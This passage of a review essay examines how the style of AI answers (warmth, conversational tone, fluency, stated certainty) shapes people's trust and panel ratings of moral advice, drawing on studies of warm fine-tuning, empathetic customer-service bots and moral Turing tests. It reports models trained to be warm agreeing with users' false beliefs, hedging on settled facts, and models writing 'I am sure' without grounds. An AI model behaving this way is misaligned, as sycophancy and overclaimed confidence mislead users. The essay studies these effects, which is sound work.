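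People who had the conversational assistant found the false information more credible. This held even when the advice was absurd, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an account of the study from Penn State, where Sundar works. But conversational style is broader than warmth. Sundar attributes some of its appeal to answers seeming tailored to one person's question, and an answer can seem tailored without being especially kind or polite.

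Liao and Sundar explain the result through what they call the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions as people can. On their account, a plain answer leaves that belief in place, which limits trust. A conversational answer makes the belief less likely to come to mind, so people trust the assistant more even though they have learned nothing about its accuracy.

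The explanation is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract, which describes the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar credited a different shortcut, based on social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. The two accounts are compatible, because something that feels like a person presumably feels less like a machine. But they could lead to different predictions about moral questions. If conversation works by weakening the belief that machines can't make subjective judgements, it might have an especially strong effect on moral advice, where people largely want subjective judgement. The experiment used only health claims, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

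Liao and Sundar also tested whether a chance to check the evidence would reduce misplaced trust. They combined each style with one of four arrangements:

- no verification tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a verification button that participants had to press before they could continue
- the same kind of button, but optional.

The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. When the check was optional, nearly half of the participants used it. They may have been more suspicious from the start, so comparing them with the others could exaggerate the tool's effect. The compulsory button avoids that problem because everyone in that condition had to press it.

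A panel that judges values can use only part of this remedy. Organizers could let members check an answer's factual claims, such as whether the law forbids what a manager wants to do, but they couldn't offer a similar check for moral claims, such as whether a person owes her sister an apology.

### Training a model to sound warm

Cheng and colleagues could choose the verdict and the tone of each reply separately in their crossed experiment. A developer who trains a model to be warm may not be able to keep them separate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small, and Alibaba's Qwen-32b.

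The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validating language. They instructed it to preserve the exact meaning, content and factual accuracy, and compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. They then trained each of the five models further on the warm replies, a process called fine-tuning.

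The researchers asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates from 4% to 35%, depending on the topic. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four topics, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine). The gap changed when the user's message contained something personal.

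| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from several regressions, so small differences between them mean little. The larger gaps suggest that warmth reduced accuracy most when an accurate answer meant contradicting someone or disappointing someone who was already sad. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.43, so the range presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

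The warm models also hedged when the user had stated no belief. Oxford Internet Institute (2026), the research centre where Ibrahim and colleagues work, published two models' answers when asked whether the Apollo Moon landings were authentic. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model answered that opinions differ and that some people have doubts. The warm answer has a friendlier tone, but it also changes the substance by dropping the claim that the landings were authentic.

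#### Cold training and other checks

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples teach, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained new versions of Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and the larger Llama on the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Further training alone therefore doesn't explain why the warm models got worse.

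The comparison is imperfect because the cold replies were also more concise and may have differed from the warm ones in other ways. But length explains little of the gap. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals (an average of 734 characters versus 877), and their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after the researchers adjusted for length.

The researchers also checked whether the warm models had simply become less capable. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, they did about as well as the originals, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would probably miss the change.

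Written instructions to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. This matters for developers who set a model's tone this way. However, all the models in the study date from 2024, and current commercial training is more elaborate. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of producing warmth will reduce accuracy.

#### Why training for tone changes substance

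This study measured the models' accuracy. Nobody chose between warm and original answers or scored them for quality. The researchers used human ratings to confirm that the trained models sounded warmer, and human annotations to check the automated scoring of errors. The study therefore can't show that people prefer warm answers or that they overlook the extra mistakes in them.

The study by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that training can link style and substance even when a developer tries to change only style. Each rewritten reply was supposed to keep its content, but models trained on thousands of them gave different answers to new questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link comes from human writing, where people who want to seem kind also soften bad news and avoid contradiction. A model that learns to sound like these people may also learn to behave like them. They also raise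 the possibility that human raters rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and that further training for warmth strengthens this pattern. They connect their findings to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 over sycophancy.

Asking a panel to compare a model with a warmer version of itself doesn't show how much a warm tone adds to approval, because the two versions may differ in substance as well as style. People may prefer the warmer version because they like its tone or because it agrees with them, and they may reject it because they noticed its errors. To isolate the effect of tone, a developer would have to take finished answers and rewrite only their tone.

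Most of the tests used questions with known answers, but the problem probably extends to personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also wrongly affirmed users more often when giving such advice. Advice about a quarrel or a diary is much closer than a quiz question to what panels judge, and it is harder to prove wrong.

### Human-likeness and the appearance of morality

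A survey by Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, found only partial support for the idea that a friendly, human-like manner produces a general halo effect. If it did, people who find chatbots more human should also credit them with better moral judgement. The 758 respondents were mostly university students in Malaysia, and two-thirds were 18 to 20 years old. They read moral dilemmas about topics such as religion, relationships and abortion, imagined asking a chatbot for advice, and rated chatbots on several qualities.

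The perceived agency rating measures how much people see the chatbot as acting on its own intentions, and the perceived morality rating measures how much they think it can tell right from wrong. The table gives the strength of each link as a path coefficient, which is how many standard deviations one rating is expected to change when another rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay constant.

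| Perceived quality of the chatbot | Link to agency | Direct link to morality | Link to morality through agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.145 | 0.008 (not significant) | 0.040 |
| Seeming alive | 0.333 | 0.051 (not significant) | 0.092 |
| Likeability | −0.002 (not significant) | 0.209 | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Intelligence | 0.041 (not significant) | 0.198 | 0.011 (not significant) |

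Human-likeness had almost no direct link to morality, and its only indirect link, through agency, was very weak. Respondents who found chatbots human-like were slightly more likely to think that chatbots act on their own intentions (0.145), and those who thought so were somewhat more likely to see them as moral (0.277). Multiplying these two figures gives an indirect link of about 0.04.

Likeability, however, did predict morality directly, with a coefficient of 0.209. This is consistent with people who find a chatbot pleasant also crediting it with a sense of right and wrong. But the same respondents gave all the ratings in one sitting, so the link can't prove a halo effect, and neither could Thorndike's officer ratings. Some respondents may have liked chatbots because they had received good advice from them.

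The survey's finding about human-likeness is weak evidence about human-like prose, the feature most relevant to a panel that reads text. Liew and colleagues dropped the statements that chatbots "communicate in a humanlike manner" and "communicate smoothly and elegantly" from the original scale because responses to them didn't fit well with the rest. The remaining statements covered whether chatbots feel natural to interact with, seem attentive and respond in a lifelike way. Ratings of human-likeness also overlapped heavily with ratings of how alive a chatbot seems, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

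Respondents reported what they thought of chatbots in general, without reading or judging any particular reply. Someone can believe that a machine has no moral sense and still approve of its advice. The survey gives reason to doubt that making a model seem more human automatically makes it seem more moral, but it doesn't show whether people rate an answer's values more highly when the answer is likeable.

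### Chatbots that annoy customers

The clearest evidence that warmth can lower approval comes from customer service. In *Bots with Empathy* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2026), Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang studied how customers respond when a chatbot acknowledges and mirrors their negative emotions after something has gone wrong. They ran three experiments, including some interactions with a live chatbot based on a language model. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), the empathetic messages often made customers judge the chatbot less competent, think worse of the service and feel less satisfied. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognize and respond to their feelings.

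The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) attributes this irritation to reactance, a negative emotional response to feeling that something threatens one's control or crosses a boundary. It also reports that empathy from a human employee remained effective. The same expression of sympathy can therefore seem considerate from a person but intrusive from a chatbot.

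This seems to contradict Liao and Sundar's finding that a conversational manner raised trust in a health assistant, but the situations differ. Their participants wanted information and had no grievance, while the customers wanted a problem fixed and may have heard sympathy as a substitute for help. The wording could matter too. An easy, conversational answer may distract people from the fact that they are dealing with a machine. A line such as "I share your frustration" may remind them of it, because it claims a feeling that few people believe a chatbot has. An experiment could test this by comparing that line with "That must be frustrating", which expresses sympathy without claiming an emotion.

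Cheerfulness also has mixed effects. In an earlier paper, *Bots with Feelings*, the same three researchers studied chatbots that expressed positive emotion through slight additions, such as a few exclamation marks or the phrase "I am excited to do so!" These additions didn't reliably raise customer satisfaction (University of South Florida, 2022). The paper proposes that customers may catch some of the good mood, which raises satisfaction, but may also find it odd that a machine claims to be excited, which breaks their expectations and lowers satisfaction.

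Zhang told the trade publication Carrier Management that positive emotion from a chatbot could help or harm, depending on the kind of relationship a customer expects from a service agent. A cheerful bot may please someone who hopes for a friendly exchange but not someone who only wants a parcel traced. These experiments took place in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a real conversation. People who now talk to such chatbots every day may find a show of emotion less strange, although the 2026 experiments suggest that not all of them are used to sympathy from a machine.

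Satisfaction with customer service differs from approval of a model's values, and a chatbot can't overstep a panel member's own boundaries when they are only reading someone else's complaint. The results still affect how organizers should interpret an average. Suppose warmth raises scores by eight points for half a panel and lowers them by eight for the other half. The average effect is zero, so an organizer might conclude that tone doesn't matter, even though it changed every member's score. A second panel with more people who enjoy chatting to machines would approve of the same answers more strongly. To detect this, organizers could ask members what they expect from an AI model before showing them any answers, then estimate the effect of tone separately for people with different expectations.

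## Does style explain why people rate AI moral answers highly?

Panels judge how a model handles moral questions, but most of the experiments above tested beliefs about facts or satisfaction with a service. In several studies, lay raters compared moral answers from AI models with those from people, and they often preferred the AI's. A reply published in 2025 attributed one of these results to style. The dispute remains open, but the experiments narrow the possible explanations.

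### Ten pairs of moral explanations

In a Turing test, a machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A machine could fail such a test on moral questions because its answers were noticeably better. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative version in 2000, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024).

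The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as shooting a dog, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters helped select the best student explanation of each act, partly by how much they agreed with it. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer each time.

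A sample of US adults, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, then judged the ten pairs. The paper's abstract gives 299 participants, the number who completed the survey. The researchers excluded 13 who failed attention or comprehension checks, leaving a final sample of 286.

Participants saw each pair side by side without labels and answered ten questions about it, such as which response they agreed with more and which author was more virtuous. Choosing GPT-4's response counted as −1, the student's as +1, and no preference as 0. Adding these values across the ten pairs gave each participant a score for each question, from −10 if they always chose GPT-4's response to +10 if they always chose the student's.

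Averaged over the ten questions, the median score was −1.40. On a typical question, a participant with this score chose GPT-4's response in one or two more pairs than the student's, which is a slight preference. The paper describes the effect size, r = −0.64, as large, but this statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4.

| Quality | Median (negative favours GPT-4) | Mean |
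|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −3.0 | −2.96 |
| Rational | −2.0 | −2.40 |
| Agreement with the response | −2.0 | −2.10 |
| Trustworthy | −1.0 | −1.54 |
| Virtuous | −1.0 | −1.17 |
| Fair | −1.0 | −1.12 |
| Better person | −1.0 | −1.08 |
| Less emotional | 0.0 | −0.34 |
| Less biased | 0.0 | −0.21 |
| Compassionate | 0.0 | 0.01 |

The last three differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for running ten tests. Of the ten measures, agreement is probably the closest to what a panel organizer wants to know. Its mean of −2.10 is roughly the score of a participant who always picks a side and chooses one side in six pairs and the other in four.

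Enthusiasm for AI can't explain the preference. Before mentioning AI, the researchers asked participants who had written the responses, and only seven people (2.5%) guessed a non-human source. Participants later said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

### What the researchers controlled

Aharoni and colleagues removed several differences of style between GPT-4's answers and the students'. They corrected the grammar in both sets, using Grammarly and their own judgement, and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion". GPT-4's first answers had been much longer than the students', so the researchers told the model to be direct and to stay under 600 characters.

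GPT-4's responses still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' responses. The researchers chose not to shorten them further because they wanted text that was natural for GPT-4. They also left the vocabulary, sentence structure and level of formality unchanged.

Deleting "In my opinion" may have made GPT-4 sound firmer compared with the students, if fewer of them had used such phrases. Almost all of GPT-4's answers had begun with it, and without it they could open with a flat verdict such as "This act is wrong." Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trust a model more when it sounds certain.

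One pair of answers shows the differences that remained. In the scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student objected that the man "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 called the threat "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and added that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm".

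Both responses condemn the robber, but they differ in their reasons as well as their prose. The student appeals to the victim's innocence, the effect on him and the robber's intentions, while GPT-4 appeals to rights and wider consequences. A rater could prefer GPT-4's reasons but find its prose stiff, or like its prose and hardly notice its reasons.

GPT-4's reasons could be written more plainly, as in this invented version: "He threatened to kill someone, and everyone has a right to be safe and to make their own choices. Buying drugs with the money would also keep his addiction going and cause more harm." Participants saw no version like this, so their choices can't show whether they would have liked the same reasons in simpler words.

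Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content "could be conceptually hard to separate" because people use cues such as word choice to infer what a message means. For example, one reader may see "personal autonomy" as only a formal phrase for freedom, while another may see a moral principle that the student's response lacks. The researchers recommend that future studies match length more closely, or even use illustrations instead of prose.

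### The published response

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a peer-reviewed response in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, presents style as the cause of the result in its title. Aharoni and colleagues had allowed that style might contribute. The response's abstract restates the original method and findings, and gives no new measurement to support the stronger claim.

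Every GPT-4 response in the original study combined GPT-4's reasons with its prose, so the ratings can't show whether style drove the preference.

Closer analysis of AI answers can show how they are written and argued, but it can't by itself show why readers approve of them. Carrasco-Farre (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, examines both the mental effort that AI arguments demand and their moral-emotional language. The effort is largely a matter of style, but moral language often expresses the reasons themselves. Kasat, Singh and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classify more than 600 answers from 13 models by stage of moral development to investigate whether models reason morally or merely sound as if they do.

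### Clues in the original ratings

In the original ratings, GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence and rationality, and it had no lead on compassion. A halo effect that raised every quality equally would not produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't favour either style or content as the explanation. Formal prose may make an author seem clever without seeming kind, and an impartial argument about rights could do the same, whatever its wording.

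On a scale from −5 to +5, GPT-4's median lead was 0.90 for harmful acts and 0.40 for breaches of convention. Hardly anyone thinks that robbing a man at gunpoint is acceptable, so the larger lead probably comes from GPT-4's reasons or prose rather than from different verdicts.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts on harmful acts more impartially and with more nuance. The British Psychological Society, in its digest, raises another explanation based on substance, that AI answers may match widely accepted moral positions. A style explanation would also need to account for why ratings differed between harmful acts, such as robbery, and breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Perhaps solemn, formal prose seems more fitting when the act is harmful.

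After participants had rated the responses, the researchers told them that a chatbot had written one in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four-fifths of participants were right more than half the time. When asked what had differed, 70% selected word choice and 70% selected length. These answers suggest that the differences in style were easy to see, but participants gave them after learning about the chatbot, so they don't show that either feature had affected the earlier ratings.

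Participants recognized GPT-4 slightly more often in responses about conventions, where its lead was smaller. If they had just liked its recognizable style, its lead should probably have been larger there. This is only weak evidence against a style explanation, because the difference in recognition was small and the features that give an AI away may not be the ones people like.

Length alone also seems unlikely to explain the high ratings. GPT-4's responses were 25% longer on average, a difference of only 81 characters, or roughly a dozen words. The gap was much larger in the experiment where Steyvers and colleagues found that length raised confidence. Still, a dozen words is enough to add another reason, as GPT-4's comment about a cycle of addiction shows.

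### AI answers to moral dilemmas

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, went further by checking whether particular features of style predicted approval. They used 60 scenarios of three types:

- non-moral questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer
- impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one
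- personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Thirty people gave a yes-or-no verdict on each scenario and wrote a justification. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, also answered each scenario 30 times. Both models are now obsolete, and Garcia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of that generation.

Another 230 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, each judged 45 or 46 of these responses. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. Agreeing with both counted as 1, agreeing with one as 0.5 and agreeing with neither as 0. Unlike the participants in Aharoni's study, these raters knew that some responses came from an AI, and they earned five cents for each correct guess.

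Raters agreed more with people's responses on non-moral questions and more with the AI's on personal dilemmas. They showed no significant preference on impersonal dilemmas. When Garcia and colleagues examined the models separately, the preference for AI on personal dilemmas was significant only for davinci-003.

If polished prose raises every answer's rating by the same amount, it can't explain these results. The AI responses were generally longer and contained fewer typos, so their ratings would also have risen on the question about buying a computer. Either the effect of polish depends on the topic, or the responses also differed in substance.

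#### Different verdicts

Davinci-003's responses differed in substance from those of the human respondents. In personal dilemmas, it endorsed sacrificing one person to save others less often than they did. A rater who thinks it wrong to push a man off a bridge will reject a response that recommends it, however well written. The verdict alone made up half of the agreement score. The other model, davinci-002, was more willing to endorse the sacrifice, and raters did not significantly prefer its responses. Raters may therefore have preferred davinci-003 mainly because they agreed with its verdicts.

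Garcia and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they did not classify each response by its moral position, but they did train a statistical model to predict agreement from the words in a justification. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. These words are partly a matter of style, but they also suggest which side the writer took. Someone who recommends pushing the man will probably mention the lives it saves, and someone who refuses may call it murder.

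The same method linked "additionally" and "reason" to responses that raters correctly attributed to an AI. GPT-4 used "Additionally" in its response about the robbery. Such formal connecting words may help readers recognize an AI, but this finding doesn't show that they make readers agree with it.

#### Length, typos and pronouns

Garcia and colleagues also tested three surface features. Raters were more likely to think that a person had written a response if it was short, contained typos or used the first person. These effects were large in the original responses, so raters had clearly noticed the features, but none of the three predicted whether raters agreed with a response. The one exception was use of the first person, which predicted agreement in a third set, described below, where the researchers had made AI responses look more human.

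According to the paper's abstract, linguistic cues influenced both detection and agreement. Apart from the one exception, the results for these surface features support that claim only for detection. These results are the best evidence in this dispute against the idea that people agree with moral answers simply because the answers are long or tidy.

The evidence has a weakness, which comes from the raters' suspicion that an AI might be the author. They agreed less with responses that they attributed to an AI, and long responses tended to make them suspect one. The overall effect of length can therefore combine two influences:

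*total effect on agreement = direct effect of length + (effect of length on belief in an AI author × effect of that belief on agreement)*

Suppose readers are 30 percentage points more likely to think a long response is AI-written than a short one, and that this belief lowers their agreement by 10 points. The indirect effect of length is then 0.30 × −10, or −3 points. If length also directly raised agreement by 3 points, the total effect would be zero. A researcher who saw only the total might conclude that length didn't matter.

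These numbers are invented, and the direct effect may have been close to zero. But most participants in Aharoni's study didn't suspect an AI, so they had no such belief to offset any liking for length. Length could still have affected their ratings, even though Garcia's study found no effect.

#### Shorter and rougher responses

The third set contained justifications written by davinci-002 and rewritten by davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues told davinci-003 to keep the meaning but use simple language, avoid abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters and make occasional spelling mistakes. They also gave it human justifications to imitate. The rewritten justifications no longer differed significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos.

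A new group of 77 people judged these responses alongside the human ones and showed no significant preference for either on personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues infer that linguistic quality probably influences whether people accept a moral judgement. This seems to conflict with their summary, where they write that agreement depends on who raters believe the author is and not directly on linguistic quality.

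The rewriting experiment supports a style explanation less than it first appears to. Raters showed no significant preference for davinci-002's rewritten responses to personal dilemmas, but they had shown none for the originals either, so there was no clear preference for the rewriting to remove. The preference for AI did differ significantly across the three sets, but that comparison included davinci-003, which gave different verdicts. The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether the preference was weaker for davinci-002's rewritten responses than for its originals.

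The rewriting may also have changed the substance. One of davinci-002's original justifications, about killing a son to save the rest of a family, was that life is inherently valuable and that nobody should have to make such a choice. It would be hard to keep both reasons in under 120 characters while avoiding abstract concepts. If raters liked such a version less, it might be because part of the argument was gone rather than because the writing was less polished.

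Aharoni and colleagues registered their two main predictions before collecting data, but Garcia and colleagues registered none of their studies. Garcia and colleagues also ran many tests across three types of scenario and several sets of responses, so some of the smaller differences they found may be due to chance. The finding that surface features affected guesses about authorship is much more secure than any explanation of why raters agreed.

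### Comparison with a professional ethicist

GPT-4 might have beaten the students in Aharoni's study because even their best explanations were fairly ordinary. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a harder comparison, between an AI's moral advice and a professional ethicist's. Garcia and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people rate AI responses higher on qualities such as intelligence and morality.

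*Scientific American* describes two comparisons of AI advice with advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Both concluded that the AI's advice was at least as good as his. One found "no significant difference" between the perceived value of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's.

A newspaper columnist writes for a living, so raters are unlikely to mark his advice down for clumsy prose. Results like these make it hard to argue that AI moral answers do well only because they are compared with answers from lay people who write badly. They also weaken the argument that the AI does well only because students reason badly.

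These comparisons don't separate the influence of content from that of style, however. An ethicist and an AI can differ in what they advise, how many considerations they mention, how much they write and how warmly they address the person asking. Equal ratings could mean that their advice is equally good and equally well written, or that the ethicist gave better advice and the AI had a more appealing style. An ethicist who writes a column also has to entertain readers, so his style may even lower his ratings when raters judge only the advice.

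The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also in Scientific American, objected to relying on casual judgements from crowd workers. His objection is stronger against the claim that AI gives good moral advice than against the claim that people approve of that advice. Lay judgements are the right ones to collect if a developer wants to know what the public accepts.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), people feel more positive about ethical advice from AI once they see how good it can be. If the advice seems good partly because of its style, then style also explains part of this change in attitude.

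### What each study excludes

None of these studies excludes style as a partial cause of the AI's high ratings, but each excludes some simpler explanations.

| Study | Explanations it largely excludes | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Liking for AI as such; the students' grammar mistakes; different verdicts on the harmful acts | Better reasons; formal wording; slightly greater length |
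| Garcia and colleagues | Liking for AI as such; a constant bonus for polished prose as the whole cause | Preferred verdicts; better reasons; effects of style that vary with the topic or that suspicion of an AI offsets |
| Dillion and colleagues | Weak human competition | Better advice; a more appealing manner |

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that style is the main cause, or that people preferred GPT-4 for its moral reasoning. For the harmful acts in Aharoni's study, the remaining possible explanations are the reasons GPT-4 gave and how it worded them. Garcia's results make the simplest versions of the style explanation less likely, but they concern older models and raters who were looking for an AI. To separate the effects of the reasons and the wording, researchers would need new ratings of the same reasons worded differently.

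## When tone is part of the behaviour being judged

If researchers ran that experiment and found that people preferred the same reasons in warmer prose, they would have measured an effect of style, but they would not have shown that anyone had made a mistake. A rater could argue that good prose is evidence of sound thinking, or that the way a model speaks to someone is itself good or bad behaviour, which a panel on values ought to judge. The first defence is much weaker for language models than for people, but the second applies to both.

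### Style as evidence

A muddled argument is hard to set out in plain steps, so people who write clearly have often thought clearly too. Research on processing fluency gives this idea some support. *Fluency Heuristic* (Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments showing that how easily something comes to mind can be a guide to facts about the world. For example, someone asked which of two cities is larger might choose the name that comes to mind faster, and would often be right because people hear more about large cities. Ease of recall differs from ease of reading, but either can be a useful cue if it tends to accompany the thing people want to know.

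*About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets* (Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, 2013) draws on a review by Herzog and Hertwig to argue that experiments make reliance on ease look worse than it is, because the simplest way to show that people use ease as a cue is to arrange for it to mislead them. Tversky and Kahneman, for example, asked people whether more English words begin with "r" or have "r" as their third letter. People wrongly chose the first position, probably because words come to mind more easily by their first letter. But the same habit gives the right answer for the fourteen consonants that are more common at the start of a word, and the wrong one for only the eight that are more common in third place.

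Many of the experiments on AI answers varied style independently of substance. Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, attached "I am sure" to answers regardless of the model's actual confidence. These experiments can show that style influences readers, but not how often it misleads them in ordinary use.

How much a reader should learn from clear prose depends on how much more often it accompanies sound reasoning than unsound reasoning:

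*odds that the reasoning is sound, after reading = odds before reading × (share of sound answers that are clear / share of unsound answers that are clear)*

Suppose that, among human writers, 80% of sound arguments are clear and 40% of unsound ones are. Clarity then doubles the odds that an argument is sound, so a reader who began at 50% should move to about 67%. If a language model writes clearly in 98% of its sound answers and 96% of its unsound ones, the same reader should move only to 50.5%. These invented figures show how a cue can become almost uninformative when nearly every answer has it. An unclear answer from this model would still be a bad sign, because its unsound answers are unclear twice as often as its sound ones, but readers would seldom see one.

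The experiments suggest that language models are closer to the second case. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 wrote bad advice in competent prose, and in Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations did not help participants spot wrong answers. The complex answers in Hosking and colleagues' study are an exception, since they contained fewer factual errors. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm even made more mistakes than the originals, so someone who knew this would have reason to trust the warmer model less.

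A reader who believes a current model's fluent answers will usually be right, but that doesn't show that fluency is good evidence of accuracy. If nearly all of the model's answers are fluent, the reader would do about as well by believing all of them.

Raters may still treat fluency in AI text as they would in human writing. *Reversing the Truth Effect* and *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* both propose that people learn from experience what ease of reading indicates. If so, most adults learned it from text that people wrote, and trusting clear prose could be a sensible habit that works badly with AI.

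The argument is weaker still for values, even with human authors. Clear writing may show that someone has thought carefully about a moral question, but people can also defend cruel policies clearly. Clarity does make reasons easier to check. That is a real merit, and raters can reward it without assuming that the reasons are good.

### Manner as conduct

Suppose a man asks a model to help him read his partner's private messages. The model could reply, "I won't help with that, because her messages are private," or it could give the same reply and add "as most adults already know." Both replies refuse for the same reason, but the second also humiliates him. A panel could reasonably accept only the first.

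Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argues against separating manners from morals, although many philosophers would call the second reply bad manners rather than bad morals. On her account, respect requires acknowledging people's worth both indirectly, by letting their interests limit what we do, and directly, by treating them politely. In her example, someone who reads an expert's papers but interrupts her and rolls his eyes when she speaks is using her expertise without properly acknowledging it.

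Buss's main argument is a thought experiment. She imagines a community in which everyone leaves everyone else free to pursue their own aims. One member could still stare into the distance or study her fingernails whenever another tried to talk to her. Buss thinks this would be a failure of respect, although it blocks nobody's choices. She doubts that anyone could prove this, and a reader who thinks such behaviour merely unpleasant may not be persuaded. But she also notes, citing the philosopher John Rawls, that people who doubt that others respect them tend to doubt that their own plans are worth carrying out. That gives even readers who doubt her main argument a reason to object to a model that belittles its users.

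A harder objection is that a language model may have no respect to express. Calhoun's account in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) largely avoids this problem. She defines civility as displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness through signs that a society recognizes. Love (2017), in *Civility*, a master's thesis on her account, quotes her example of a man who carefully walks around his neighbour's lawn while saying, "Don't worry, I won't step on your precious grass." He does what the neighbour wants but is uncivil about it, much like the second reply to the man who asked about the messages. For Calhoun, an action can display disrespect even when nobody intends any. A panel that accepts her view can call a reply uncivil without deciding whether the model has intentions.

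Love objects that this view gives too much authority to social convention. He imagines Mina, who lives under a dictator whose agents killed her family. Custom requires guests to bless the dictator's name when they enter a house, but she bows to her hosts and thanks them instead. By the local rules she has displayed disrespect, although she acted out of affection. For the same reason, raters might give low marks to a model that declined to follow a demeaning custom, but those marks would not establish that it had behaved badly.

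Raters also have different conventions of politeness. Buss repeats the philosopher David Hume's observation that a Spanish host left his house before his guest, to show that the guest was now its master, while hosts elsewhere left last out of deference. Each custom could look rude to someone who knew only the other. OpenAI's panel covered 19 countries, so its members may have disagreed about whether a reply was respectful without any of them being wrong.

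People's standards for tone probably overlap to some extent, however. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) compared polite speech in Tamil, English and the Mayan language Tzeltal, and found close parallels in how people construct it. Their model, which covers both polite friendliness and polite formality, rests on the idea of "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. A refusal threatens face because it withholds something a person wanted and may imply that they were wrong to ask. Careful wording reduces that threat without changing the decision. Some people will prefer a friendly refusal and others a formal one, but a reply that mocks the person is not polite in either way.

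An organizer who removes tone before a panel sees the answers therefore also removes some of the behaviour the panel should judge.

### Overclaiming

Expressed certainty is also a matter of conduct, because "I am sure" tells the reader how far to rely on an answer. A person who says it without good grounds misleads the listener, which is a form of dishonesty even if the answer turns out to be correct. A language model can be dishonest in the full sense only if it has beliefs to misreport. But Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities contain useful information about likely errors. If a model gives an answer a probability of 55% and writes "I am sure", its words conflict with that information and encourage too much trust.

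Raters can rarely detect overconfidence from one answer. Suppose a model writes "I am sure" in 100 answers and only 60 of them are right. The model is badly overconfident, yet each of the 60 correct answers looks fine to a rater who checks it. To judge this, a panel would need to see how often the model's confident answers are correct.

Expressing too much doubt can also mislead. The warm model's answer that opinions differ on the Moon landings made a settled matter sound open. Moral questions have no answer key for checking how often a model is right, but its answers can still overclaim, for instance by stating that everyone agrees with a verdict many people reject.

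### A test for distortion

Some style effects are legitimate, so an organizer needs a way to identify those that aren't. Under one possible test, a style effect is a distortion if the stylistic feature both changes a rater's answer to a question it is irrelevant to and does so in a way the rater would reject after learning about it.

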